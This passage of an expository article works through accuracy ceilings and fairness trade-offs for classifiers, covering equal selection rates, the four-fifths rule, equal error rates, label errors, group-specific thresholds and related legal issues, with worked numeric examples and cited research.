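Now suppose that both groups have the same selection rate, SR. The distance from BR₁ to BR₂ cannot be greater than the distance from BR₁ to SR plus the distance from SR to BR₂. Therefore:

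BR₁ − BR₂ ≤ |BR₁ − SR| + |SR − BR₂| ≤ error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2

At least one group must then have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. The base rates of the lender's applicant groups differ by 25 points, so if their approval rates are equal, at least one group has an error rate of 12.5% or more.

If the selection rates differ by Δ, the same argument needs one more step, from one selection rate to the other. The two error rates then add up to at least BR₁ − BR₂ − |Δ|, which is |Δ| lower than the bound for equal selection rates.

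Zhao and Gordon show that the bound is tight with an extreme example in which everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative. Selecting everybody gives error rates of 0 and 1, which add up to the base-rate gap of 1. In the less extreme case of the 50 people, the classifier at the ceiling has error rates of 0 in group 1 and 1.43/15 = 0.095 in group 2, which again add up to the gap.

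The sum treats the groups equally regardless of their size. To get the overall error rate, we have to weight each group's error rate by its share of the population. Both shares are at least as large as the smaller one, so:

overall error rate ≥ (smaller group's share) · (error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2) ≥ (smaller group's share) · (BR₁ − BR₂)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the accuracy ceiling A*. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) uses the same weighting step for models that predict a number, such as a student's grades, instead of a yes or no.

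Zhao also points out a problem with using overall accuracy to measure the effect of equalising selection rates. When one group is small, overall accuracy can stay high because few people need to be misclassified. With a 10% minority and a base-rate gap of 0.3, a classifier can equalise selection rates and still be 97% accurate. But all of its mistakes may be in the minority, in which case it misclassifies 30% of that group. Zhao therefore recommends the balanced error rate, the plain average of the two groups' error rates. When selection rates are equal, this average is at least half the base-rate gap regardless of group sizes, or 15% in this example.

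Figures from the Adult census dataset show how far a real model can be from these limits. Zhao and Gordon report that women are 32.7% of the sample, and that 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes, a gap of 0.197. The accuracy ceiling is therefore 1 − 0.327 × 0.197 = 0.936, or 93.6%. Their ordinary neural network has a disparity of 0.189 and an accuracy of 84.3%, nine points below the ceiling. When they trained it as strongly as they could to hide gender, disparity fell to 0.028 and accuracy to 79.9%. The error rates for men and women then added up to 0.360, more than twice the bound's minimum of 0.169. Most of the error comes from the features' limited ability to predict income, which a proof with known outcomes leaves out.

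## Proof with other measures: selection ratios, fixed places, error rates and wrong labels

The ceilings so far assume that equal treatment means equal selection rates, that the classifier can select any number of people, and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Changing the first two assumptions gives different ceilings. The table shows the highest accuracy that any classifier, including a randomised one, can reach under each requirement, for the 50 people and for the lender's 1,000 applicants.

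| Requirement | 50 people | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 0.971 | 0.90 |
| Group 2's selection rate is at least four-fifths of group 1's | 0.997 | 0.948 |
| Equal selection rates, and only as many places as there are positives | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Equal error rates | 1 | 1 |
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | 0.6 | 0.5 |

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies compare groups' selection rates in hiring by their ratio. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Four agencies issued the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 80%, because an employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to show that the test was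 valid, and validation was complex and expensive.

The perfect classifier for the 50 people fails this test because it selects 33.3% of group 2 and 42.9% of group 1, a ratio of 0.78. Accepting one group 2 negative as well raises the ratio to 0.93 and lowers accuracy only to 0.98. A randomised rule that accepts that person with probability 1/7 also passes, with the accuracy of 0.997 shown in the table.

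The general ceiling follows from the same reasoning as before. A classifier passes if SR₂ is at least 0.8 · SR₁, and the perfect classifier falls short by 0.8 · BR₁ − BR₂. Accepting group 2 negatives closes this shortfall at a price of group 2's share of the population. Rejecting group 1 positives costs 1.25 times group 1's share, because lowering SR₁ by one point lowers the target by only 0.8 points. The ceiling is therefore:

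A = 1 − min[share₂, 1.25 · share₁] · (0.8 · BR₁ − BR₂)

If BR₂ is already at least 80% of BR₁, the perfect classifier passes and the rule imposes no limit.

A ratio also depends on how many people the classifier selects overall. Rates of 60% and 50% pass the rule, while rates of 12% and 2% fail it badly, though both pairs differ by ten points. The earlier model that selects 17 people in group 1 and 5 in group 2 has a disparity of 0.152, an accuracy of 0.76 and a ratio of 0.69. A classifier that selects all 20 positives, 9 of group 1's negatives and 3 of group 2's has the same disparity and accuracy but a ratio of 0.78. Classifiers at the same point in the polygon can therefore have different ratios, and a firm can often raise its ratio just by selecting more people from both groups.

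Raghavan and Kim object in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that software developers treat the four-fifths rule as a legal standard, which it has never been. The agencies called it a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and the Supreme Court noted in 1988 that courts had used it as no more than that. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, by Watkins and Chen (2024), similarly criticises responsible AI researchers for detaching one part of the law from its context.

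The other objection is that the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule because it disadvantaged men. Courts therefore usually ask whether a gap could have arisen by chance. If both sexes had a 25% chance of being hired, a gap of at least ten points in either direction would appear about one time in eight at the larger firm and four times in five at the smaller one. Neither firm's gap would be statistically significant at the common 5% cutoff.

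The rule may also soon lose much of its official standing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the agency's part of the Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

### A fixed number of places

The way to equalise selection rates among the 50 people that loses the least accuracy is to accept 1.43 extra people from group 2, on average. A university with 20 places or a lender with a fixed budget cannot accept extra people. If the classifier must select exactly 20 people, the best rule with equal rates is the deterministic one described earlier, which replaces one group 1 positive with one group 2 negative and has an accuracy of 0.96.

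To get the general formula, suppose there are as many places as positives. The common selection rate must then equal the base rate of the whole population, which is share₁ · BR₁ + share₂ · BR₂. The two groups' selection rates have to move by different amounts to reach it:

- Group 1's rate falls by share₂ · (BR₁ − BR₂).
- Group 2's rate rises by share₁ · (BR₁ − BR₂).

In both groups, multiplying the change by the group's size gives Kamiran and Calders's number of paired changes, n · share₁ · share₂ · (BR₁ − BR₂), where n is the whole population. Each replacement makes two mistakes, so the ceiling is:

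A = 1 − 2 · share₁ · share₂ · (BR₁ − BR₂)

No rule can do better, because a group's error rate is always at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate.

For the lender, the formula gives 0.88, with 60 replacements. Fixing the number of places multiplies the loss of accuracy by twice the larger group's share. This factor is 1 when the two groups are equal in size, so no extra accuracy is lost, and 1.8 when the minority is 10% of the total.

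The limit disappears when places are scarce enough. If only 10 of the 50 people can get a place, a rule can select 7 positives from group 1 and 3 from group 2. Both selection rates are then 20% and everyone selected is a positive, so no rule with 10 places is more accurate. In general, equal rates reduce accuracy only if the share of people selected lies between the two base rates. That means 17 to 21 places for the 50 people, and between 350 and 600 loans for the lender. On these figures, a highly selective employer could not blame unequal base rates for unequal hiring, though it could still argue that it cannot tell who the positives are.

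### Equal error rates

Another standard, equal error rates, compares only people with the same true outcome. It requires repayers to have the same chance of approval in both groups, and defaulters to have the same chance of approval in both groups. A perfect classifier meets this standard because it makes no errors, so the maximum accuracy is 1 whatever the base rates are.

Equal error rates usually lead to unequal selection rates. Each group's selection rate is made up of its selected positives and its selected negatives:

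SR₁ = BR₁ · TPR + (1 − BR₁) · FPR

SR₂ = BR₂ · TPR + (1 − BR₂) · FPR

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

Δ = (BR₁ − BR₂) · (TPR − FPR)

A classifier that selects 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in both groups therefore has a disparity of 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057 among the 50 people. TPR − FPR is also the utility at λ = 1, so among classifiers with equal error rates, disparity is proportional to utility and never exceeds the gap in base rates.

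The lender's 30-point disparity is larger than its 25-point gap in base rates, so its error rates must differ between the groups. It approves 83% of repayers in group 1 but only 64% in group 2, and 25% of defaulters in group 1 but only 12% in group 2. Overall, it approves 78% of repayers and 18% of defaulters. If it applied those rates to both groups, its disparity would be 0.25 × (0.78 − 0.18), or 15 points. The alternative that moved 36 approvals from group 1 to group 2 also has a 15-point disparity, and its error rates in the two groups are within a percentage point of each other. To reduce the disparity further with the same overall rates, the lender would have to approve repayers or defaulters more often in group 2 than in group 1.

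Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) use this relationship in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* to show when a classifier can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates. Δ is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, a defaulter is as likely to be approved as a repayer, so the classifier is no better than approving applicants at random.

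Their example is a bank with 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay a mortgage, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 10% would. They compare three classifiers:

| Classifier | TPR (experienced / young) | FPR (experienced / young) | Selection rate (experienced / young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

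Classifier A has equal error rates and equal selection rates across the two groups, but its selections don't depend on whether a worker would repay. Classifier B has equal error rates but unequal selection rates. Classifier C has equal selection rates, but a young worker who would default is more than twice as likely to be selected as an experienced worker who would default.

Among the 50 people, a rule that meets both standards must select the same fraction of all four cells. Its accuracy is 0.6 minus 0.2 times that fraction, so the most accurate such rule selects nobody. Requiring only equal selection rates and equal true positive rates still allows the original ceiling of 0.971, because the rule that reaches it accepts every positive in both groups. That rule's false positive rates are 0 in group 1 and 14% in group 2.

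The conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates differs from a better-known one about risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the latter in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), after a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Their theorem applies to calibrated scores, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% in each group turn out to be positive. A calibrated score can have the same average among positives in both groups, and the same average among negatives, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction does not resolve the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates, because each group's selection rate then equals its base rate, and the base rates differ.

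Someone who sees only selection rates can therefore misjudge a classifier, since groups can have unequal selection rates but equal error rates, or the reverse. Bargh and colleagues note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when assessing risk profiling, without explicitly mentioning error rates. They advise investigators to look for a difference in base rates before drawing conclusions, even if they can only estimate it. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle which standard should apply.

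### How often classifiers meet each standard by chance

Group sizes and base rates also affect how easily a classifier can satisfy a fairness standard by accident. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among eight outcomes (true and false positives and negatives in each of two groups). They calculated six fairness measures for each division and examined how the results varied with the share of positives and the group sizes.

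The chance of exactly equal selection rates stayed almost constant. Equal true positive rates became more likely when positives were rare, and equal false positive rates when negatives were rare, because a rate based on few people can take only a few values. If each group has one positive, each group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, and the two rates match in half of all cases.

The 50 people show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of the 22,176 possible combinations of counts, 6.3% have equal true positive rates, 4.8% have equal false positive rates and 1.1% have equal selection rates. Only six combinations meet all three conditions.

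Brzezinski and colleagues also report that perfect fairness is possible at any level of accuracy. This is consistent with the ceiling because they fixed only the group sizes and the overall share of positives, not each group's base rate. Their count includes populations with equal base rates, where a perfect classifier has no disparity.

They treat every combination as equally probable, but acknowledge that this is a strong assumption because real classifiers usually do better than chance. They therefore also trained six types of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult census data. The gap in selection rates was again among the most stable measures, while the gap in true positive rates became erratic when positives were rare. They drew these samples so that men and women had equal base rates, so the experiment tests the stability of the measures and not the accuracy ceiling.

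### Wrong labels

All these ceilings rely on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose one of group 2's ten recorded negatives is really a positive. Group 2's base rate is then 6 in 15, or 40%, so the gap in base rates falls from 0.095 to 0.029 and the accuracy ceiling with equal selection rates rises from 0.971 to 0.991. If instead one of group 2's recorded positives is really a negative, the gap widens to 0.162 and the ceiling falls to 0.951.

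The first of these errors can also make a better classifier look worse. A classifier that matches the records exactly rejects the mislabelled person, so it appears to be 100% accurate, with a disparity of 0.095. A classifier that is right about everyone accepts that person, so it has a disparity of 0.029 but appears to be only 98% accurate. The second classifier is better on both measures, but a court that relied on the records would think that lowering the disparity had reduced accuracy. Laufer and colleagues note that an algorithm can sometimes improve accuracy and fairness together, citing *Unlocking Fairness* by Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) among other work.

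Label errors that affect both groups equally shrink the recorded gap in base rates. If the same fraction e of labels is wrong in each group and for each true outcome, the recorded base rate is e + (1 − 2e) · BR, so the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 25 points would appear as 20, and someone using the lender's records would calculate a ceiling of 0.92 instead of the true 0.90. Label errors can therefore make the limit look stricter or looser than it is, depending partly on whether they are concentrated in one group.

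How much doubt is reasonable depends on where the labels come from. Whether someone repaid a loan is largely a matter of fact. Errors in group 2's records could explain the lender's whole gap in base rates only if 100 of that group's 260 recorded defaulters had in fact repaid. Labels based on human judgement, such as past hiring decisions, are less reliable because they may reflect earlier discrimination. Bargh and colleagues urge caution about any error rates calculated from them. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff could argue that the firm's data or its choice of what to predict is flawed. Laufer and colleagues deliberately leave such challenges out of their analysis.

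### Alternatives that harm applicants

Even with correct labels, a smaller gap does not always help applicants. In the lender's case, the harm came from approving more people who would default. The proof in the first version of the Laufer paper uses an example where the harm comes from refusing loans.

In that example, applicants fall into four types, with a 0%, 50%, 70% or 100% chance of repaying. The original classifier rejects only the first type, so it approves all of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The alternative also rejects applicants with a 50% chance, who make up 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. Both selection rates therefore fall to 20%, and the disparity drops from 70 percentage points to zero.

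Whether this is an improvement depends on λ. With λ = 2, the firm gains because it avoids many defaults. If λ is 0.5 for applicants, because they value a good loan more than they fear a default, they lose. Nobody receives a loan who did not have one before, and some people in group 2 who would have repaid are now refused. (The paper's appendix gives the two values of λ the wrong way round. With λ = 0.5 for the firm, the alternative would fail to meet its needs.)

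The same thing can happen among the 50 people. The table compares the classifier that has an accuracy of 0.76 with two alternatives.

| Classifier | Group 1 (positives, negatives) | Group 2 (positives, negatives) | Disparity | Firm's utility (λ = 2) | Applicants' utility (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 5 | 3, 2 | 0.152 | 0.283 | 0.633 |
| Fewer approvals | 10, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
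| Better choices | 12, 3 | 4, 2 | 0.029 | 0.467 | 0.717 |

The first alternative narrows the gap and benefits the firm, but its only effect on group 2 is to refuse one more person who would repay. It still counts as a less discriminatory alternative under the usual definition. Laufer and colleagues propose requiring an alternative to be good enough at both values of λ, which would rule it out. The second alternative meets this requirement and has an even smaller gap.

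The paper argues that the extra requirement would add little work to the search. Choosing λ for applicants is harder, because the value of a loan varies from person to person and neither firms nor regulators can observe it directly. The formula may also be unsuitable outside lending. Someone may benefit from a job even if the employer later considers the hire a mistake, and a positive λ would then count that benefit as a harm.

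## Theory of what features allow: the best trade-off without knowing outcomes

The main objection to the polygon is that real classifiers must decide from features without knowing outcomes, so no real lender can achieve most of the combinations it contains.

Suppose each of the 50 people has a score with three levels, and a lender knows only each person's score and group.

| Score | Group 1 | Positives | Group 2 | Positives |
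|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 9 (75%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Middle | 10 | 4 (40%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Low | 13 | 2 (15%) | 6 | 0 (0%) |

The lender knows the percentages, but it cannot tell apart two people who have the same score and belong to the same group.

### The most accurate rule for a given set of features

The Bayes-optimal classifier selects a person if the probability of a positive outcome, given the features, is at least 1/2. No other rule based on the same features has higher expected accuracy, because the opposite of any Bayes-optimal decision would be wrong at least as often as right.

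For the 50 people, this rule selects only the high scorers. It accepts 12 positives and 4 negatives, so its accuracy is 0.76. The selection rates are 34.3% in group 1 and 26.7% in group 2, a disparity of 0.076. The perfect classifier at the top of the polygon is 24 percentage points more accurate, and no training method could recover any of that difference from this score.

### A separate threshold for each group

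To lower the disparity, the lender has to select more people from group 2 or fewer from group 1. It loses the least accuracy by starting with the people closest to the threshold, who are the rejected members of group 2 most likely to repay and the accepted members of group 1 least likely to repay. The resulting rule has a separate threshold for each group.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved that this form is optimal when selection rates must be equal. For any selection rate in a group, it is best to select the people with the highest probabilities, which amounts to applying a threshold. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) extended the result to rules that only have to keep the gap in selection rates below a limit or satisfy a ratio such as the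 four-fifths rule.

How far should each threshold move? Let t be the accuracy that the lender gives up per unit of disparity removed. Selecting one more person with probability p changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and so changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/n. It also changes disparity by 1/n₁ or −1/n₂. Weighing the two effects gives:

- Group 1: select if p is at least 1/2 + t/(2 · share₁)
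- Group 2: select if p is at least 1/2 − t/(2 · share₂)

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift. The smaller group's threshold moves more because each decision in that group has a larger effect on its selection rate.

For the 50 people, selection rates become equal at t = 0.06, where group 2's threshold falls to 0.40 and group 1's rises to 0.543. Nobody in group 1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.543, so group 1's selections stay the same. Group 2's five middle scorers are exactly at their threshold, and the rule selects 1.14 of them on average, which brings both rates to 34.3%. Each of these selections reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so accuracy falls only from 0.76 to 0.755.

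This rule needs a lottery among group 2's middle scorers. A lender that had to treat all five alike could select them all, but group 2's selection rate would then rise to 60% and accuracy would fall to 0.74. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that probabilities vary continuously, with no cluster of people at any single value, so deterministic thresholds are enough. Most real scores have far more levels than the three in this example, so they come closer to meeting that assumption.

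Reducing disparity lowers accuracy less here than on the edge of the polygon, where each unit of disparity removed lowers accuracy by 0.3. Accepting a known negative adds one mistake, while accepting someone with a 40% chance of repaying, instead of rejecting them, adds only 0.2 mistakes on average. Uncertainty greatly reduces the accuracy a lender can reach, but it also makes many decisions close calls, which can be changed with little further loss of accuracy.

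With continuous probabilities, some people are always very near the decision threshold, so the first small reductions in disparity barely lower accuracy and later ones lower it more. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) compares two artificial populations. Any trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a straight line when the features determine the outcome, and a curve when the probability of a positive outcome rises smoothly with the feature.

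### Rules that ignore group membership

Now suppose the lender may use only the score. People with the same score must then have the same chance of selection in both groups, so the lender can reach a much smaller range of combinations of accuracy and disparity. High scorers make up 34% of group 1 and 27% of group 2, while middle scorers make up 29% of group 1 and 33% of group 2. The lender can narrow the gap in selection rates by selecting middle scorers from both groups or by rejecting high scorers.

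Selecting every high and middle scorer lowers the disparity to 0.029 and the accuracy to 0.70. To close the rest of the gap, the best group-blind rule rejects 6 of the 16 high scorers by lottery, although each has a 75% chance of repaying, and still approves every middle scorer, whose chance is 40%. Both selection rates are then 50% and accuracy is 0.64, only four percentage points better than selecting nobody.

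Menon and Williamson derived the general form of the best group-blind rule. It has a different threshold for each set of features, depending on how strongly those features suggest membership of group 1. If q is the probability that a person with given features belongs to group 1, the threshold is:

1/2 + t · (q − share₁)/(2 · share₁ · share₂)

Group 1 makes up 70% of the population but 75% of high scorers, so the threshold for high scorers rises. It makes up only 67% of middle scorers, so their threshold falls. At equal selection rates, t is 2.1 and the thresholds are 75% for high scorers, 33% for middle scorers and 42% for low scorers. If the features fully determine group membership, q is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the two group thresholds above. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of correction to people who belong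 to several protected groups at once.

A developer can apply the formula by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining their predictions. Changing t moves the rule along the frontier without retraining either model.

Such a rule never uses a person's recorded group, but it does use a guess about it. Lipton and colleagues object to this in methods that use group membership to train a model that doesn't use it when deciding. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring depended only on work experience, and the men had more experience on average. The data also included hair length, which had no bearing on hiring. One of these methods brought the hiring rates for men and women close together by rewarding long hair. It helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired.

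With group thresholds, by contrast, a woman never loses out to a less qualified woman. The employer can also require that no woman is worse off than under the original rule. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for the same pair of selection rates, a group-blind rule is never more accurate than the best group-aware one. They add that group-blind methods give developers a reason to collect features that predict only group membership.

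*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes a related criticism about incentives. In its example, a group-blind method favours applicants from subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those from subfields with more men, such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women would then disadvantage a woman who enters machine learning.

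### Where the trade-off begins

The table gives the highest accuracy at three levels of disparity, depending on what the classifier knows about the 50 people.

| Disparity | Known outcomes | Score and group | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.994 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.029 | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.971 | 0.755 | 0.64 |

At an accuracy of 0.76, the polygon allows any disparity from −0.629 to 0.629. With this score, however, exactly one rule has an expected accuracy of 0.76, and its disparity is 0.076. Any reduction in that disparity lowers expected accuracy. The trade-off can therefore begin at the best attainable accuracy, however low that is, and a firm that had built the best possible model could truthfully claim that reducing the disparity would make it less accurate.

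The claim is much weaker for a model even slightly less accurate than the best. At an accuracy of 0.74, group-aware rules based on this score can have any disparity from −0.257 to 0.219. A group-aware lender at this accuracy could equalise selection rates and gain accuracy at the same time. A group-blind lender at 0.74 could not get the disparity below 0.060.

The trade-off also depends on how the lender weighs its mistakes. If it maximises the utility TPR − λ · FPR with λ = 1, the best threshold for these 50 people is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Accepting a middle scorer then leaves utility unchanged, so a group-aware lender can equalise the selection rates without losing utility. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves more generally that if the best unconstrained rule already keeps the disparity within the required limit, it remains the best rule under that limit.

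When outcomes are unknown, a trade-off can remain even if the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that 40% of each group would repay. The features divide group 1 into two halves, with repayment chances of 70% and 10%, but don't distinguish between members of group 2, who all have a 40% chance. The most accurate rule selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 2, a gap of 50 points. A perfectly accurate classifier, given the outcomes, would select 40% of each group and have no gap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different spreads.

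They also estimated the trade-off with data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. "Selecting" a defendant here means detaining them before trial, and a positive is someone police arrested for a violent crime within two years. They trained a risk model that did not use race and looked for the best rules that detain 30% of defendants.

With a single threshold, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalizing these rates required a separate threshold for each race. That change would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and an estimated 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single-threshold rule would have released.

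These figures describe the best rules for one model and one set of features, so a better model could change them. They are also based on arrests as a measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could distort that measure, though they expect less distortion for violent crime than for minor offences.

### When the best rule prefers people with worse prospects

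The early theorems cover particular fairness measures, and most require exact equality. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a more general result for the whole frontier. They measure fairness by each group's average benefit, where a person's benefit may depend on both the decision and the true outcome. Every rule on the frontier then applies a deterministic threshold in each group to the probability of a positive outcome.

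The theorem assumes that the decision and the outcome each have two possible values and that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities. Benefits and harms can differ between groups, but must be the same for all members of a group who have the same decision and outcome. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can set a separate rule for each group and that fairness is measured by a single score, so it does not cover a requirement to equalise true positive rates and false positive rates at the same time.

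To prove this, Wilms and Heitz start from a rule that is not a threshold rule. They raise the chance of selection at one probability level and adjust it at another to keep the group's average benefit the same. They show that some adjustment of this kind always improves the decision-maker's utility, so the original rule was not on the frontier.

A threshold can be an upper limit, selecting only people whose probability is below it. This can happen when a decision helps some people and harms others, but not with selection rates, which count every selection equally.

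In one synthetic example, treatment gives an ill patient a benefit of 1 and a healthy patient a benefit of −1. The clinic gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. When the gap in average benefit between the groups has to be below 0.18, the best rule uses an ordinary threshold in one group and an upper limit in the other.

If one group is better off, the clinic can narrow the gap by withholding treatment from some of that group's members. For each unit of benefit it removes, the clinic loses 1 unit of utility if it refuses a patient who is certainly ill, and 2 units if it refuses a patient with a 60% chance of being ill. It therefore narrows the gap with the least loss of utility by refusing the patients who need treatment most.

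*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) had already found such rules for measures that compare people who received the same decision. Few clinics would want to use one, which is a good reason not to consider a rule justified just because it is on the frontier.

### Estimating the frontier for a real population

Wilms and Heitz propose using their frontier to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If a firm's system is on the frontier, no other rule based on the same features can reduce the disparity without losing performance. If the system is well inside the frontier, a better rule exists in principle, whatever method the firm used to train its model. Drawing the frontier requires only the distribution of probabilities within each group, not a prediction for every possible combination of features.

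They tested this on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people without giving it the protected attribute. They then evaluated 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on 40,222 other people and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both accuracy and disparity. The frontier these pairs formed was clearly better than that of PF-SMG, a training algorithm that searches for good trade-offs without using the protected attribute to make decisions.

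Group thresholds explain only part of the difference. The two frontiers already differed at their most accurate points, where the best threshold is the same for both groups. Wilms and Heitz attribute this part to the limitations of PF-SMG, which only approximates a sharp cut-off. At a disparity of 0.05, its decisions resembled a blurred version of two group thresholds, even though it had no data on group membership. Presumably the other features were informative enough about membership. Wilms and Heitz expect other algorithms to behave similarly, but they call their observation anecdotal.

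*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs even less data. It uses only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome, and no features.

The method uses the fact that the Bayes-optimal classifier decides correctly about a person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Averaged over the 50 people, this probability is 0.76, the same accuracy we found by counting. To estimate the rest of the frontier, Sharma and colleagues use one sample to estimate the group shares, which determine the thresholds, and a separate sample to estimate the expected error and disparity. They repeat this for different values of t, narrowing the range each time, until the disparity is close to the target.

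They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- Synthetic data with 100 features, for which they could calculate the true probabilities.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of images that about 50 people each had labelled. The share of people who chose a label served as its probability. One division of the image categories, such as animals and artefacts, stood in for the outcome and another for the groups.
- Adult, with probabilities from a logistic regression.

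Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had lower error than the trained classifiers at the same disparity, and it varied least between runs. Only MIFPO, another method for computing the frontier, had lower error still, in almost all the tests on selection rates. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can reach. Many of the trained classifiers, like PF-SMG, also fell short of the best possible accuracy without any fairness requirement, so part of a classifier's distance from the frontier can be ordinary inaccuracy.

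The Adult result is the weakest of the three as evidence about real people. The method never compares its estimates with actual outcomes, so the curve shows what would be possible if the logistic regression's probabilities were correct. Sharma and colleagues prove their guarantees for accurate probabilities and leave noisy ones to future work. Even with accurate probabilities, one of their bounds requires more than 860,000 people to guarantee an error estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Such bounds cover the worst case, and a smaller sample is often enough.

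Wrong probabilities can mislead a court in either direction. For example, a lender could look worse than it is if a model gave the high scorers a 90% chance of repaying instead of 75%. The estimated best accuracy for the 50 people would then be 0.81, which no rule based on the score can reach.

A crude model has the opposite effect. Suppose a lender's score did not distinguish high from middle scorers. Its most accurate rule would select both, with an accuracy of 0.70 and a disparity of 0.029. That rule is on the frontier for the crude score, so the lender would seem to have no better option. But a group-aware rule using the three-level score has an accuracy of 0.757 at the same disparity. A defendant's estimate from its own model therefore cannot show that no better alternative exists, because the plaintiff could build a better model.

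### How the choice of features moves the frontier

A firm also decides what to measure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which 20% of defendants in each racial group would reoffend and the court detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. An official who wants to release all white defendants uses detailed records to give black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are correct on average at every level and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains the black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

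The paper compares this to redlining, the practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood while ignoring information about individual borrowers. It reports no evidence that organisations do this deliberately with risk scores, but carelessness could have the same effect. A frontier calculated from such scores would treat the ignored information as if it were unavailable.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator who controls what data an algorithm may use, while someone who cares only about accuracy designs the algorithm. It measures fairness by the gap between the groups' error rates, so its results do not carry over directly to selection rates.

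Their main condition is group balance. Inputs are group-balanced if the algorithm that is best for each group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. When the other inputs are group-balanced, completely banning group membership as an input leaves every regulator worse off, whatever weight they give to accuracy and fairness. Once group membership is available, excluding any other input that would affect decisions is also a mistake.

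The second conclusion may fail if the law forbids the use of group membership. Liang and colleagues give the example of US university admissions after the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race. Some regulators might then do best by excluding test scores altogether. Whether a particular feature helps can therefore depend on whether the algorithm is also allowed to use group membership.

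### The legal problem with group thresholds

The rule that equalises selection rates at an accuracy of 0.755 gives a middle scorer in group 2 a 23% chance of a loan. A middle scorer in group 1 has the same 40% chance of repaying but never gets a loan. Because they differ only in their group, an unsuccessful applicant from group 1 could bring a claim of disparate treatment. A lender that adopted the rule to avoid a discrimination case over unequal selection rates would risk losing a case on these grounds.

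Race-specific thresholds also pose a constitutional problem for public bodies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court using them could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They expect US courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard for equal-protection review. They suggest other ways to reduce the harm while keeping one threshold. A court system could collect better data, detain fewer people from every group, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

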